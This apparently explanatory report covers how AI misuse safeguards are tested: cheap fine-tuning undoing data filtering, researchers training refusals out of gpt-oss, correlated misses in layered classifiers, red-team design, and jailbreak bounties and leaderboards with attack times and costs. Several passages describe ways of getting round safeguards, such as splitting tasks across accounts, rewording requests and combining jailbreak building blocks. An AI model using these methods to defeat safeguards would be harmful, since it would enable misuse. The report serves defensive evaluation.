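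One test of the filtering compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left its score on other proteins almost unchanged. The filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the viral score by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it.

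But most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. For the influenza family, the drop was 0.018, close to zero. A developer worried about pandemic flu would get little from this filter, at least on this task, and could not tell that from the average.

The filter was also cheap to undo. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12–20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47–79. At 650 million parameters, recovering performance on the viruses that the team classed as pathogens of concern took less than half the computing needed for the slowest group, mostly viruses that infect bacteria. Costs rose with model size, so filtering might be an obstacle in much larger models, but nobody has shown this yet.

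Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored part of its lost viral ability. Its viral score rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model (about 0.26). The same training raised the unfiltered model's score to about 0.31, so the gap between the two models shrank by only about a fifth when both were retrained. Testers should compare the retrained filtered model with the original model to judge what someone modifying it can now do, and with the retrained unfiltered model to judge how much difference the filter still makes.

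The team trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The recovery costs exclude finding the data, which is reasonable because most of it is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and may need controls on access to models or data. The experiment makes data controls look more promising, since the models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also saw a case for data controls after coding agents rebuilt a closed tool.

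### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers can also assume that a safeguard won't last and ask how bad the result would be. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined someone skilled at modifying models who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They played that part themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods to modify the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

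First, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's scores on general science questions held up. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another for hacking, on 264 practice challenges. The released model refused every question in a written set about making biological threats, so it scored 0. The biology version beat the expert baseline of about 20%, but it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

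The hacking version improved only slightly. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from weaknesses such as poor time management.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether someone could bring the model up to "High" capability by retraining it. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model stayed below that level. In most of OpenAI's own tests, the retrained versions also scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High.

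OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that on most tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

This is a stronger basis for release than a high refusal rate, because it doesn't rely on refusals. Someone else modifying the model might still do better than OpenAI did, because the researchers used fairly simple tools and did not put back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. Their comparison with other open models was stricter for gpt-oss, since they retrained it but not the competitors.

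OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss, yet in the same test the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without that reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is much weaker than removing it. But a developer that reports having "filtered" its data may have achieved very little.

The worst-case argument works only while the model is weak enough. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued. They also warned against looking only at marginal risk. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last open model, each can pass a marginal test while the total risk rises to a level nobody would have accepted in one step.

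### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and whose weights it published in November. The model's hacking ability had risen steadily during development, although according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), nobody had set out to train it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of training, where the model learns by trial and error. For the open release it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

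Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model received the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and had three attempts to write an attack that took control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
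| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cut the score by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth. Without it, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain. The released model still solves well over twice as many of these tasks as the one it replaced, although Moonshot can correctly say that it reduced the model's hacking ability.

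The comparison with and without the removal is useful evidence, and more developers should publish one. But it only measures the effect of the removal. Whether the released model is safe enough depends on its 81% score and on what people can do with a model at that level. The comparison also does not test durability, which would require retraining the released model on the missing material. That hardly matters in this case, because retraining that restored everything Moonshot took out would add only 9.5 points, and many people would not bother to retrain the model for that gain.

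Filtering probably achieved less here than in the biology experiments because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model trained without virology can still be good at chemistry or law, but it is much harder to make one that can repair flaws in code without being able to exploit them.

Moonshot judged the release by a relative standard. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. It also counts open and closed models equally, even though the developer of an equally capable closed model can monitor and ban users. The score for DeepSeek's model supports Moonshot's case better, because it suggests that attackers could already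 download a model at least as good at this task.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated corporate networks. UK AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks, as Martin reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), and each successful attack cost about $42. The testers did not need to jailbreak or modify the model, so they had no refusals on these tasks to test for durability.

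## Testing safeguards in combination

AI developers typically layer several safeguards instead of relying on one, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google DeepMind's approach, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), combines training the model to refuse harmful requests with monitoring its use and restricting who can use dangerous capabilities.

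Developers layer safeguards because no known safeguard is reliable enough by itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the common comparison to slices of Swiss cheese, where something can pass through the whole stack only if the holes line up. If one safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests and another misses 20%, then 2% should get past both, but only if the two safeguards fail independently.

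### Why separate miss rates can't be multiplied

The correct formula for two safeguards, A and B, is:

> joint miss rate = A's miss rate × B's miss rate on the requests that A let through

Testing B by itself doesn't give the last term, because the requests that get past A may be unusually hard for B too. Evaluators have to run both safeguards on the same requests. The smallest complete test has four conditions. Suppose they send the same 1,000 harmful requests to a model under each one:

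| Safeguards switched on | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| A only | 90 |
| B only | 180 |
| A and B | 60 |

The model fails on 100 of the requests even without safeguards, so neither safeguard should get credit for those. Of the other 900, A misses 10% and B misses 20%. If their misses were independent, 900 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 18 requests would get past both, but 60 do. B stops 80% of the 900 requests but only a third of the 90 that A misses, so the two safeguards tend to miss the same requests.

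B is still worth having because it cuts the successes from 90 to 60. But a developer who had tested A and B separately and multiplied the results would have reported less than a third of the true number. The separate results are compatible with any combined number of successes from 0 to 90. Without a combined test, a cautious developer should assume that B adds nothing and that the number is 90.

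Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relation using a correlation, which makes it easier to compare one pair of safeguards with another. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, then:

> joint miss rate = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only when *r* is zero. In the example, *r* is about 0.39. With these miss rates it can't go above 0.67, where B would catch nothing that A missed.

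### Shared blind spots

Layers that work in similar ways tend to miss the same things. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for AI agents, using 560 proposed actions that a safeguard ought to block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. The measured rate was 5.2%, so each judge missed about half of what the other let through. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

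Using judges from different companies recovered little of the lost protection. A developer that adds a second language-model classifier from another supplier may therefore get much less independence than it expects.

Yang's test included no attacker who adapted, so it does not show that every stack needs a list of rules. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, an area they did not target. Yang also tried to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, but found only that no link had appeared.

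Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%. But the enlarged rule layer caught nothing extra when combined with any three of the judges, because at least one of those judges already caught each item the new rules added. A developer that reported only the rule layer's miss rate would therefore have overstated the benefit of the new rules.

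Blind spots may overlap because the safeguards work alike or because some requests are hard for any safeguard to stop. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to shared difficulty, depending on how difficulty was measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack repeatedly against a model with no safeguards, and the successes in different runs had a correlation of 0.62. They then attacked seven safeguards separately and found that some harmful requests were easier to get answered regardless of the safeguard, with no pair's failures clearly more correlated than the runs without safeguards.

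The reason safeguards miss the same requests affects how to fix the problem, but it shouldn't affect the estimate of risk, because the joint miss rate is the same whatever the cause. If two classifiers share a weakness because they work alike, replacing one with a different kind of safeguard should help. If certain requests are hard for any safeguard to catch, a different kind may miss them too, and the developer would do better to study those requests.

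The people who build safeguards and the people who test them can also share blind spots. A team that designed a classifier around one assumption about how attackers behave is likely to rely on the same assumption when testing it. Shah and colleagues recommend that the red team be separate from the people who develop the mitigations, either as an independent internal team or as outside partners.

### Attacking the assembled system

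"Combined failure" can refer to several different measurements. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three:

- An attacker works against each safeguard separately, with different prompts for each, and evaluators count the harmful topics on which every safeguard failed.
- Evaluators give every safeguard the same prompt and count the prompts that all of them miss.
- An attacker works against the whole stack at once, and evaluators count the successes.

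The joint miss formula applies to safeguards that see the same prompt. A release decision depends on what an attacker can do to the whole stack, and neither of the other measurements reliably predicts that. The changes that get a prompt past one filter may cause another filter to catch it, which would make the stack stronger than the separate results suggest. Safeguards can also interfere with each other.

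Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with 100 harmful requests and a stack that included filters, probes, a system prompt encouraging refusal and a guard model, which is a classifier for requests and answers. The guard model provided nearly all of the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, so they also ran the stack without it. Their tests of each safeguard separately predicted that 47% of attacks would get past the remaining six, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% by itself. Combining the six therefore lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points compared with the best one alone, less than half of the 18 points that the separate tests predicted.

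Part of that gap is probably due to chance in the separate tests. An automated attack sometimes fails on a topic where it would have succeeded on another run. If it fails by chance against just one of the six safeguards, the calculation counts that topic as safe.

The calculation also underestimated how often the seven-safeguard stack would refuse honest users. Adding up each safeguard's false refusals on 100 harmless prompts gave a prediction of 60, but the stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions that the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

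These results are weak evidence about the strength of today's commercial systems. The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and the protected system refused 83% of harmless prompts, which is too many for a commercial product. The results are better evidence about the method of calculation, which was also too optimistic on a second model with stronger safety training. It predicted that 1.3% of attacks on that model would get past the six safeguards, but 6.3% did.

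A developer also can't rely on another developer's results. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, tested under identical conditions, differed more than a hundredfold. NIST suggests that developers who add safeguards in response to a problem consider repeating the red-team exercise with the new safeguards in place. This is sensible because tests of individual safeguards can be poor predictors of how well they work together.

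### Ablation and the number of combinations

Evaluators can find out what each safeguard contributes to the stack by running a full factorial test, which covers every combination of safeguards. Each safeguard can be on or off, so two safeguards give the four conditions in the example above, and six give 2⁶ = 64. With 1,000 requests per combination, evaluators would have 64,000 results to grade.

The usual alternative to testing every combination of safeguards is leave-one-out ablation, in which evaluators test the full set once, then again with each safeguard removed in turn. Six safeguards need seven runs instead of 64, or 7,000 results if each run produces 1,000. If each run takes a human red team 40 hours, leave-one-out ablation takes 280 hours and testing every combination takes 2,560. Testing every combination with human red teams has another problem, because people who have broken one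 combination use what they learned on the next.

Leave-one-out ablation undervalues safeguards that back each other up. In the four-condition example, removing A raises the number of successful requests from 60 to 180, and removing B raises it from 60 to 90. By this measure, A blocks 120 requests and B blocks 30, but together they block 840. Either safeguard alone would have stopped the other 690, so those requests stay blocked when only one is removed.

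Yang's judges provide a real example. One of them, GPT-5.5, often asked for human review when it was unsure. Those requests count as catches only if someone is there to do the review. If nobody is, GPT-5.5's own miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%. On that stricter count, the full panel of GPT-5.5 and three Claude models missed 19 of the 560 actions. Removing one Claude model added 0, 3 or 6 misses, depending on the model. Removing all three added 36, because GPT-5.5 alone missed 55. A developer who added up the separate results might have expected only about nine more.

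Removing safeguards two at a time would have given some warning of this. Six safeguards form 15 pairs, so testing the full set, each single removal and each double removal takes 22 runs. These runs expose any two safeguards that can each make up for the loss of the other, but they can still miss a group of three in which any one makes up for the loss of the other two.

Evaluators can sometimes compare combinations of safeguards without running most of them. If a safeguard only allows or blocks, they can let every request continue to the end, record what each safeguard would have decided, and work out the combinations afterwards. Yang compared stacks this way. Safeguards that change the model's answer need separate runs, because an output classifier can't judge an answer that the model never wrote. A stack with four classifiers and two safeguards that change the answer would need four runs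 to cover all 64 combinations. This method works only for fixed requests, because an attacker who adapts would have tried something different against each combination.

Developers should prioritize testing the combinations that customers use. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, since a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms or to different groups of users. A good result for a consumer chatbot is weak evidence that safeguards are adequate in a business version that lacks one of the chatbot's classifiers.

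### Testing bans and patches separately

Some safeguards are awkward to include in a combined test, so evaluators can test them separately and add their effect to the combined result. Clymer and colleagues do this with bans. The main red team keeps its accounts while a second team measures the delay that bans cause, and that delay is added to the main team's time.

Suppose a tester spends 30 hours getting ten harmful requests answered and would have been banned five times along the way. If the second team typically needs six hours to obtain a working replacement account, the tester's total becomes 30 + 5 × 6 = 60 hours. This penalty also gives the main red team a reason to avoid bans, as a real attacker would. The developer then uses the adjusted times to estimate how many people would persist and cause harm. The developer needs to run the ban test only once for a given set of identity checks,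 rather than in every exercise.

This design avoids one of the mistakes of simple multiplication. A jailbreak that the classifiers miss won't lead to a ban either. The main test tracks when each tester would have lost an account, so it adds no ban delay to an undetected jailbreak. A developer that added an average ban delay to every attack would overstate its protection against the most dangerous ones, which avoid bans.

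The addition still relies on the assumption that replacing the fifth account takes as long as replacing the first. It might take longer if the person runs out of identities, or almost no time if they prepared several accounts in advance. The ban team could check this by obtaining several replacements in a row instead of one.

Patching needs a different kind of test, because an ordinary red-team test would make it look too weak. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer collects newly discovered jailbreaks and retrains the model and its classifiers against them every 24 hours. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can work through the entire list of harmful requests in an afternoon, before the next update. But a real attacker has to act on each answer, such as by trying it in a laboratory, and may only be able to use a few answers a day. By the time they need more, the jailbreak may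 no longer work.

The paper's solution is to patch the safeguards during the test, either every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. That number is the most successful requests an attacker could benefit from in a day, which experts estimate at three in the paper's example. If the test list contains 60 requests, a tester with one jailbreak gets three answers and then faces an updated system. They can't collect all 60 answers unless the jailbreak still works after the update or they find others.

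If the safeguards are good, testers may find so few jailbreaks that the developer learns almost nothing about how well it can patch them. Clymer and colleagues suggest a separate evaluation for this case. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it to make several variations and gives each one to a different member of the red team. Each variation shows how long the attack would have remained useful in slightly different circumstances. This produces more data from a rare event, but because the variations all come from one jailbreak, they show how well the developer can patch that weakness and are much weaker evidence about the next one.

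The procedure also assumes that the developer learns about the jailbreak. In the example, the developer learns of new jailbreaks from classifier flags, internet reports and a bounty scheme. An attacker who finds a jailbreak, keeps it secret and triggers no flags could keep using it, so evaluators should include some cases in which the developer never learns of the jailbreak.

### Harm spread over requests, accounts and models

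Layered systems have failed when attackers could tell which layer had stopped them, because they could then work on one layer at a time. Tests that score each request separately also miss harmful tasks that someone splits across several requests, accounts or models. Red-teamers should therefore see the same error messages customers see, and evaluators should measure what a person achieves over a whole project.

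Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, similarly recommends that oversight systems monitor a user's entire course of action as well as individual outputs. It also recommends that red-teamers test these systems by trying to complete a harmful task without being detected. Such a test starts with a task from the threat profile and a list of the information someone would need to complete it. The testers then get accounts and enough time to work as a real attacker might.

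Clymer and colleagues let their red team reword a request, break it into parts, use other AI models and combine material from any number of conversations. The grader scores the assembled material as a whole. Suppose a tester asks 200 questions over two weeks, and each looks harmless by itself. Scoring each request separately would find no harmful answers. But if the assembled material contains 15 of the 20 details that the task requires, the score for the whole account is 75%, and the safeguards have largely failed.

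Evaluators also need to record when the system flagged the misuse. A flag on the tenth question is much more useful than one on the 190th, when the person already has most of what they came for. Evaluators can test whether a developer can link accounts by dividing a task among several accounts and checking whether the system treats them as one project. They should also include legitimate users with similar interests, such as a research group whose members ask related questions about the same virus, because linking those accounts and banning the whole group would be a serious mistake.

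A task split across several companies' models is harder to judge because no single developer sees all of it, and each can truthfully say that its model gave only harmless-looking help. Evaluators can roughly estimate one model's contribution by having two groups attempt the same task, one with all the models and tools and the other with everything except that model. If both groups do equally well, the model added little, even if the people using it succeeded.

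These tests produce far fewer data points than messages. One tester's 200 questions count as a single attempt at the task, so a test with ten testers has ten results. If all ten fail, the true success rate for people like them could still plausibly be as high as 26%. Tests scored per request give much more precise estimates, which may be one reason they remain popular, but they measure only how often safeguards stop individual requests, not how often people fail at the whole task.

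GovAI finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't cover all of the others, which include access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all of these into overall "safeguard levels" that a developer could compare with the abilities of different attackers. A single level would be easier to use than a dozen separate scores, but it would need to come from testing the safeguards together. Calculating it from the separate scores would introduce the same errors as multiplying miss rates.

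## How to run a red-team test that counts as evidence

A successful red-team attack proves that the safeguard can be broken. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong or the testers may have had too little time, skill or motivation. Much of the work of designing a test goes into ruling out the second explanation.

### The goal, the team and its incentives

NIST recommends giving the red team a clearly defined task and a way to measure success. An instruction to "look for dangerous answers" would let the team count one careless reply as a success. A better goal might be to get detailed answers to nine out of ten listed questions about making a nerve agent, using a single technique and an ordinary paid account. The developer should set the threshold for a successful attack before the test. Otherwise, a developer keen to release the model may decide afterwards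 that eight answers out of ten was a failed attack.

NIST suggests comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant threat actor. If the threat profile describes a criminal who might persist for a month, a two-day test is probably too short, even with more skilled testers. A test on chemical weapons needs chemists as well as skilled jailbreakers, because a jailbreaker may not notice that an answer is useless.

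The testers should be independent of the developer and have no reason to want the attack to fail. An employee has such a reason if finding a serious flaw would delay a launch, and an outside company may have one if it hopes for another contract. Developers do bring in outside testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a later generation of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, for attacking versions of the system.

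Pay also affects how hard testers try. Those who earn an hourly rate have little financial reason to continue once the obvious attacks have failed. A bounty for each success will make testers try harder, but they will aim at whatever the scoring rule rewards.

Red-teaming usually means breaking a service's rules. NIST suggests that developers waive the terms of service and legal liability for the red team, and publish a promise not to sue other outside researchers who act in good faith or restrict their accounts. Without this protection, some good testers will stay away, and others may avoid the attacks most likely to get them into trouble. Testers also need somewhere to report what they find. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer concrete ways to report a jailbreak.

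NIST asks developers to document the red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, and its own interpretation of the result. That interpretation can matter a lot when an attack fails, because a team that ran out of ideas in the first week provides better evidence for the safeguard than one that was still making steady progress when the test ended.

### Making up for a small team

A red team of twenty working for a week puts in about 800 hours, which the public might spend attacking a popular model in a single afternoon. A developer can't hire enough testers to match this, so NIST suggests making the team's job easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. At a minimum, the team should know as much about the system as an attacker could find out.

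Extra access saves testers time that an attacker would spend guessing. A developer might explain how its safeguards fit together, tell testers which one blocked each attempt, or show them how close a message came to triggering a classifier. Security testers call this partial inside knowledge grey-box access. If testers still fail with this help, their failure is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same failure by people who saw only a refusal message.

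Nobody knows how much faster this access makes testers. If it makes them ten times faster, 800 hours of testing equals 8,000 hours of attacks by equally skilled members of the public. The factor could be two or a hundred, and it probably differs between safeguards. Developers should therefore be wary of using a favourable guess to claim that a small test matches the effort a large public could put into attacks.

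Success with extra access is also ambiguous, because an ordinary user might not have managed it. NIST suggests finding the minimum level of access at which the team succeeds. The team could begin with an ordinary account and receive more information in stages, recording when each attack first works. A safeguard that the team bypasses only after seeing the classifier's scores is stronger than one it bypasses on the first day with a public account, though that advantage may disappear if the details leak.

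### Measuring evasion effort

A sufficiently skilled team usually gets through eventually, so a pass-or-fail result is not very informative for most systems. Measuring evasion effort is more useful because it can distinguish a safeguard that lasts ten minutes from one that lasts a month. The developer can also compare that effort with the patience and budget in the threat profile.

Testers should record the time spent finding an attack separately from the time spent using it. Suppose a tester spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak, then ten minutes on each request. Getting 50 requests answered takes the tester about 48 hours, but someone who reads about the jailbreak on a forum needs only about eight. NIST therefore advises developers to consider what the public may learn about bypassing the safeguards, and how quickly they could fix a flaw after learning of it.

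An estimate of how long it takes to defeat a safeguard has to include the testers who gave up. Suppose three out of five testers succeed, after 12, 20 and 35 hours, and the other two stop after 40 hours each. The successful testers took about 22 hours on average, but the whole team spent 147 hours, or 49 hours per success. Leaving out the two failures would make the safeguard look less than half as strong.

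The time needed to break a safeguard depends heavily on who is attacking it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a red-teamer at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". An attack that takes seven hours for a professional who breaks models every day might take a novice months, or the novice might never succeed. But a novice who finds the professional's method online might need only ten minutes.

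### Keeping test attacks out of training

A developer shouldn't train a safeguard on the red team's inputs while the test is running. The developer knows that every message from the team's accounts is part of an attack, but it would have to pick out a real attacker's messages from millions of others. Training on the team's messages would therefore make the developer look much better at responding to attacks than it is.

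After the test, the developer should use the successful attacks to improve the safeguard, then measure the improvement with new attack techniques, not just rewordings of the old ones. If a developer trains a classifier on 900 versions of one trick and tests it on another 100, the test measures only how well the classifier catches that trick.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts for testing. These used techniques and text changes absent from the part of the training process that generated variations. The attempts worked 86% of the time on a model without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. No single text change got all ten test questions answered, which the researchers took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. These results are encouraging, but the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers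 as a human attacker would.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

Sharma and colleagues also ran a large test with people, which remains a useful example although the models are now old. They received 800 applications, invited 405 people, and estimate that 183 of them took an active part. Over two months, these people tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An early set of classifiers checked the participants' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, with smaller payments for partial success.

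An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from the model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

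The test followed much of NIST's advice. The participants knew how the system was arranged, had a clear goal, and for most of the programme could resubmit after learning which answers had passed. Two features make the result less impressive:

- The classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refused everything would have done even better in the test, so a failed attack means little without the false-refusal rate.
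- Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. Skilled attackers can often earn more than that elsewhere, though the chance of a $15,000 prize may have made up for it.

The scoring rule also influenced what people tried. In the best reports, participants mostly reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or got the model to give very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was a weaker point than the classifiers. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

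In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking the demo. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one.

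The demo was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unpatched all week. Even so, an organisation that stopped testing on the fifth day would have reported that nobody got through.

### The AI Security Institute's attack times

Small expert teams have had more success than these crowds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Davies mentions that the institute, working with Anthropic on its classifiers, found several attacks and helped fix them. The classifier versions differed from the one in the bounty, so this isn't a direct comparison,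 but it suggests that skill and access can matter more than hours spent.

The attacks have also become harder to find, at least for some models. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the first and over 7 hours to break the second.

That is real progress, although 7 hours is still less than one working day for an expert. The two times also measure somewhat different things. The first system was broken with a jailbreak that was already public, so the 10 minutes excludes the work of inventing it. The 7 hours for the second system includes developing a new jailbreak. If somebody published that jailbreak and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the second system might be broken in minutes too. But Davies explains that his team's methods improve whenever defences do, so the improvement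 in the safeguards may be larger than 40-fold when measured against an attacker of constant skill.

The time needed to jailbreak a single model varies with the type of request. In one of Davies's examples, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that reports only its biology result is therefore probably reporting on its best-defended subject. Across providers, attacks on recent models took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. More capable models aren't much better protected by default. In a public attack competition, scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

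Automation may change these figures again. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the difficulty of an attack depends less on expert hours and more on computing power and how many attempts the service allows before banning the account.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The institute does not name the models in its main comparison, but FAR.AI names the ones it tested. It ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

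The researchers broke mostly public jailbreak techniques down into 67 building blocks, which fit together in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. Each one had to pass three rounds:

1. The combination faced eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It advanced in any domain where it worked on at least four.
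2. It then faced 24 new requests in that domain and advanced if it worked on at least half.
3. Finally, it faced the domain's full set of 72. If it worked on at least 75% of them, the researchers counted it as a universal jailbreak.

This saved money because most combinations failed the first round. The newest models, tested in late June and July 2026, had the following results.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
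|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. The automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised, so a technique might have to work on nearly every request to reach a measured success rate of 75%. Both models did better on biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak in either.

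Timm and colleagues calculated average costs by dividing what they spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This makes a model look cheap to break if most of the jailbreaks are small variations on one idea, and it doesn't describe an attacker who needs only one. They therefore made a second estimate for someone who tries combinations one at a time, screens each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on 103, which is enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable reliability. After an adjustment for near-duplicates, the cost for each domain except biology was $102–206 for Grok and $307–581 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards, compared with $206 under the stricter method.

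Timm and colleagues got the same ranking of the models however they did the calculation, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would have to build one or copy someone else's jailbreak.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did much better against these attacks. But FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a model's responses because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, even though it considers them especially useful against strong safeguards. FAR.AI had also helped Anthropic test its classifiers earlier, so Anthropic may already have seen and fixed some of the same techniques. Those fixes would be an improvement, but they would make FAR.AI's attacks a weaker test of how well Claude resists unfamiliar ones.

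FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. But the UK institute developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

OpenAI reports in its system card, *GPT-5.6*, that it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the model. According to a summary of the card by the security company Penligent, the UK institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. The institute developed some of them within hours, with extensive grey-box access. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after OpenAI published the card and found none.

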